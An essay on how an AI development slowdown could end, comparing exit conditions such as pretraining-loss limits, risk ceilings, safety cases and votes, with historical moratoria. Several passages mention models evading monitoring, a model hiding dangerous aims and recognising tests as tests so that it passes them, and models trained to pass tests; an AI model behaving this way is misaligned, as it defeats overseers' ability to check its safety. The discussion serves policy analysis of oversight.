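Regulators and company leaders could publicly commit to a standard of conduct before a crisis, including a duty to report findings that embarrass them. This would make it easier to hold them to account later, but someone inclined to dismiss warnings might sign it too. Showing the evidence to people with different interests seems more promising. Chinese auditors have little reason to overlook a danger in an American data centre, though they might exaggerate one to hold the United States back. Open research also lets outsiders check the claims of both sides. None of this helps much if everyone has the same reason to overlook a danger, for example if both governments badly want the growth that continual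 learning would bring.

### Ways to end a slowdown

The same problem returns when someone has to decide whether to lift the restrictions. The table compares five kinds of exit condition.

| Exit condition | Who could meet it | How someone could fake it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Anyone who waits | No need to | Whoever can extend the slowdown |
| A capability limit, lifted at a safety milestone | Developers with better monitoring | Make a model score lower, or declare the milestone met too soon | Anyone who must agree that the milestone is met |
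| A ceiling on risk | Developers whose assessors estimate a low risk | Choose optimistic assessors | Cautious assessors |
| A safety case | Developers with a convincing argument | Leave out awkward evidence, or train a model to pass the tests | Auditors who remain unconvinced |
| A political vote | A large enough majority | Mislead voters about the danger | A minority with a veto |

A date is the easiest condition to check when deciding whether to end a slowdown, but it arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Amodei's waiting period has a fixed length, but a government agency could extend it, so its end would depend partly on the agency's judgement. Anthropic itself decides when its own training delay ends, and Lotz reports that the company would extend it beyond six weeks if it needed to.

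A company could also make the end of its pause depend on its rivals. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argued against the view that a responsible AI company must stop even if everyone else keeps racing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that a better version would have the company stop capability research, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause. He acknowledged that the evidence of whether others had followed would be ambiguous, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence. A rival might slow down only a little, or announce a pause that it had already planned. The paused company would have to interpret this while falling behind, which would give it a reason to conclude that nobody had followed.

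### A limit on capability

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a shared limit based on *pretraining loss* (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first main stage of training. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −log *p*, and its overall loss is the average over many pieces. *Perplexity* is the same measure in another form.

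Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as this figure falls to about 0.68–0.70, though he does not know which ones (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well. Developers would agree not to go beyond a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

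Even the measurement is disputed. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 3, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into three. Their losses per token are 1.5 and 1, so the second would seem closer to the limit. OpenAI employees answered that this is easy to adjust for, and it is, for example by measuring loss per character. Davidmanheim objects that a company acting in good faith would not leave its competitors to explain why a common rule needs changing to be fair.

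Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea of shared measures but describes three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect what a model learns later in training, during reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, includes his comparison of four OpenAI models.

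| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as good. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to manipulate than most other measures, unless a company deliberately worsens its result on a particular set of texts. A company close to a limit would have reason to do that.

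Kaplan still worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Drawing on Anthropic's reply, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods. Kaplan would therefore also track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

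These extra measures would make the limit harder to avoid, but they would leave open who decides when to lift it. If the companies build the new monitoring tools, test them and declare the milestone met, they are judging their own work. If every company has to agree, one that has fallen behind could keep finding fault with the tools to hold back the leader. An outside body could decide instead, but it would need a clearer milestone than Pachocki has given so far.

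### A ceiling on risk

Limiting risk directly would avoid having to guess which capabilities are dangerous. In August, the AI Futures Project described this as its best guess at the ideal system. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company could lower its risk by using algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, and it could progress faster whenever it had good evidence that doing so was safe.

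A limit of 1% a month is much less strict than it sounds. If a company creates exactly that risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* months is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The table also shows the result for five companies whose risks are independent.

| Time at the ceiling | One company | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 5% |
| 1 year | 11% | 45% |
| 5 years | 45% | 95% |
| 10 years | 70% | 99.8% |

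The AI Futures Project gives 1% only as an example, and companies might stay well below it most of the time. But keeping the total risk from one company below 1% over a slowdown as long as Plan A's would require a monthly ceiling of about 0.008%, or one in 12,000.

Nobody could check such estimates against experience. If the true risk were 1% a month, the chance of a year without a catastrophe would be 89%. At 5% a month it would still be 54%, so a catastrophe-free year would hardly show which estimate was right. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that assessing risk is subjective, which makes this system more vulnerable than simpler rules to an incompetent or malicious government.

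### Safety cases in August and November

The assessors would rely heavily on safety cases. By November, many people in the industry wanted to base pacing on them directly, so that a company would have to stop if auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Westover (2026) argues against this in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the AI Futures Project's blog.

Some of the objections apply even if the auditors are always right. A system that only blocks dangerous uses of a model does not stop spies from stealing the algorithms. It also lets development continue until just before it becomes dangerous, and the measures for stopping it may work less well than expected. A promise to stop later is less convincing to other countries than slowing down now. Developers might also avoid testing their models on tasks where the models could behave badly, which would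 leave people with a false sense of security.

Westover also doubts that the auditors would judge correctly. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Companies would press hard to continue, so auditors might approve dangerous models and make them look respectable. Without clear standards, auditors could also favour some companies or hold everyone back for too long.

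A rough calculation shows how much evidence a safety case might need. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding dangerous aims, and they want enough evidence to lower that estimate to 1%. They need evidence that is about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If a safe model always passes a given test and a dangerous one passes half the time, each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe, so five passes would be enough if the tests were independent. But a model that recognises one test as a test will probably recognise the others too, in which case the last four passes add very little.

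The difference from August is smaller than it appears. The AI Futures Project had always put assessed risk last in its sequence of rules because that rule would take time to prepare, and Westover still wants governments to use risk assessments when choosing a pace. The change came from others, who now proposed to start with safety cases. As a stopgap, Westover would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or would limit the compute they use for it. Auditors could check these rules without deciding whether a model was safe.

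Amodei would give auditors and officials more to judge by letting the government block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Covering training and internal use partly answers Westover's complaint about acting only when a company deploys a model, but officials would still lack a mature science of risk. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable at present, but still supports giving the government this power because he doesn't think companies can be trusted to weigh the public's interests against their own.

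This position is reasonable for deciding whether to allow a particular model, but it makes safety cases a poor way to decide when to end a slowdown. If no one can make a convincing case, honest auditors would keep the restrictions indefinitely and weak ones would lift them too soon. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post thinks we are unlikely to find strong evidence soon that resuming is safe, even if it is.

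### A pause that never ends

If technical tests cannot settle the matter, politicians will probably have to. According to Astral Codex Ten, Belrose predicted in 2023 that lifting a pause would become a culture war issue with little connection to safety research. She also expected participating countries to quarrel over when to resume, while progress elsewhere would put them under pressure to lift the restrictions all at once.

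In the same debate, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) worried that a pause might never end. He pointed to temporary bans that became permanent and to regulators so strict that American companies almost stopped building nuclear power plants for decades. He thought an indefinite pause would either collapse, with companies suddenly using all the compute that had built up, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to survive. He was more open to a licensing system.

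Some people would welcome an indefinite pause. Alexander's broad category of plans for a global pause includes measures to "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely. But in 2023 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a future without AI would probably be short and grim. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a future without AI would end in extinction or steep decline within a century at more than 50%.

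KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it unlikely that people would go an extremely long time without restarting AI development, because they would not forget a technology that valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues instead that AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would break this momentum and probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding. Afterwards, in this view, only the slow improvement of chips would drive progress.

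Wolajacy's argument is stronger against a complete shutdown than against a slowdown in which companies keep selling their existing models. A company with paying customers would still have money and a reason to build something better. The history of nuclear power weakens Grace's argument, because construction did not come back quickly even though nuclear power was also valuable and people still knew how it worked.

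### How earlier moratoria ended

Three earlier moratoria lasted between seven months and just over three years.

| Moratorium | Length | What people did with the time | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | 7 months | Ranked the experiments by risk and planned safeguards | Scientists agreed on rules at a conference |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | 38 months | Studied risks and benefits, wrote a review policy | The government adopted the policy |
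| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958–61 | 34 months | Negotiated a test ban, studied how to detect tests | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

*Recombinant DNA.* In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume. Riskier experiments would need stronger precautions, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and researchers would continue to put off the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

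The scientists ended the pause because they had agreed on precautions, though they had not yet shown that the experiments were safe. Agreeing on precautions is much easier than making a convincing safety case. But they could contain a dangerous bacterium with a sealed room and a weakened strain, and no one knows of an equivalent for a superintelligence. The field was also small, with hardly any commercial interests at stake. The scientists largely made the decision themselves, and it would be much harder to defend letting companies do the same when they expect to take most people's jobs.

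*Gain-of-function research.* In October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause was to end when a new policy was adopted, not on a set date or at a set level of risk. A government advisory board and the National Academies held meetings, and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote an analysis of about 1,000 pages. The firm mostly compared the risks of different experiments with each other, because data on laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate absolute risks reliably. People assessing AI would have the same trouble with a monthly ceiling.

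The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a system for reviewing such projects. By then it had exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had halted. The panel that reviewed later projects worked largely in private, so outsiders could not easily judge its decisions. The pause produced a review procedure but no agreement on how much risk was acceptable, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. The comparison with AI is limited because the government controlled the funding and no company was racing to sell the results. The pause also did not bind privately funded work or other countries.

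The closest parallel to a deal between the United States and China is the pause in nuclear tests that began in late 1958. It rested on separate declarations by the three nuclear powers, without a treaty or inspectors. Diplomats in Geneva negotiated over a permanent ban but could not agree on inspections, mainly because small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice before doing so. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in 1960.

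The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest explosion ever made. It could not have organised these so quickly without preparing during the pause. This supports the fear that if a slowdown collapses, rivals could release whatever they built up during it. But negotiations and research on detection during the pause also helped prepare the test ban treaty of 1963.

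AI development would be harder to monitor than nuclear testing and more tempting to resume. Other countries could detect a large nuclear explosion from far away, but a training run produces no such signal. The nuclear powers already had weapons that could deter an attack, so one more series of tests was unlikely to give either side lasting control over the other. A government might expect superintelligence to give it that kind of control.

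None of these pauses became permanent, which counts a little against Barnett's worry. His example of the ban on aboveground nuclear tests is a poor one, because the 1963 treaty was never meant to be temporary. Two other cases support his worry better. In 1992, Congress imposed a nine-month pause on American nuclear tests, and thirty years later the United States had still not resumed testing. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and promised to review the decision by 1990, and the ban is still in force.

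The International Whaling Commission can set new catch limits only with a three-quarters majority, so a minority of members can keep the ban on commercial whaling in place even if the scientific evidence changes. Japan, which wanted to resume commercial whaling, left the Commission in 2019. Under a similar rule for AI, a group of cautious countries could keep the restrictions in place until a frustrated great power left the agreement. If the restrictions instead expired unless every party voted to renew them, either the United States or China could end the slowdown by not voting.
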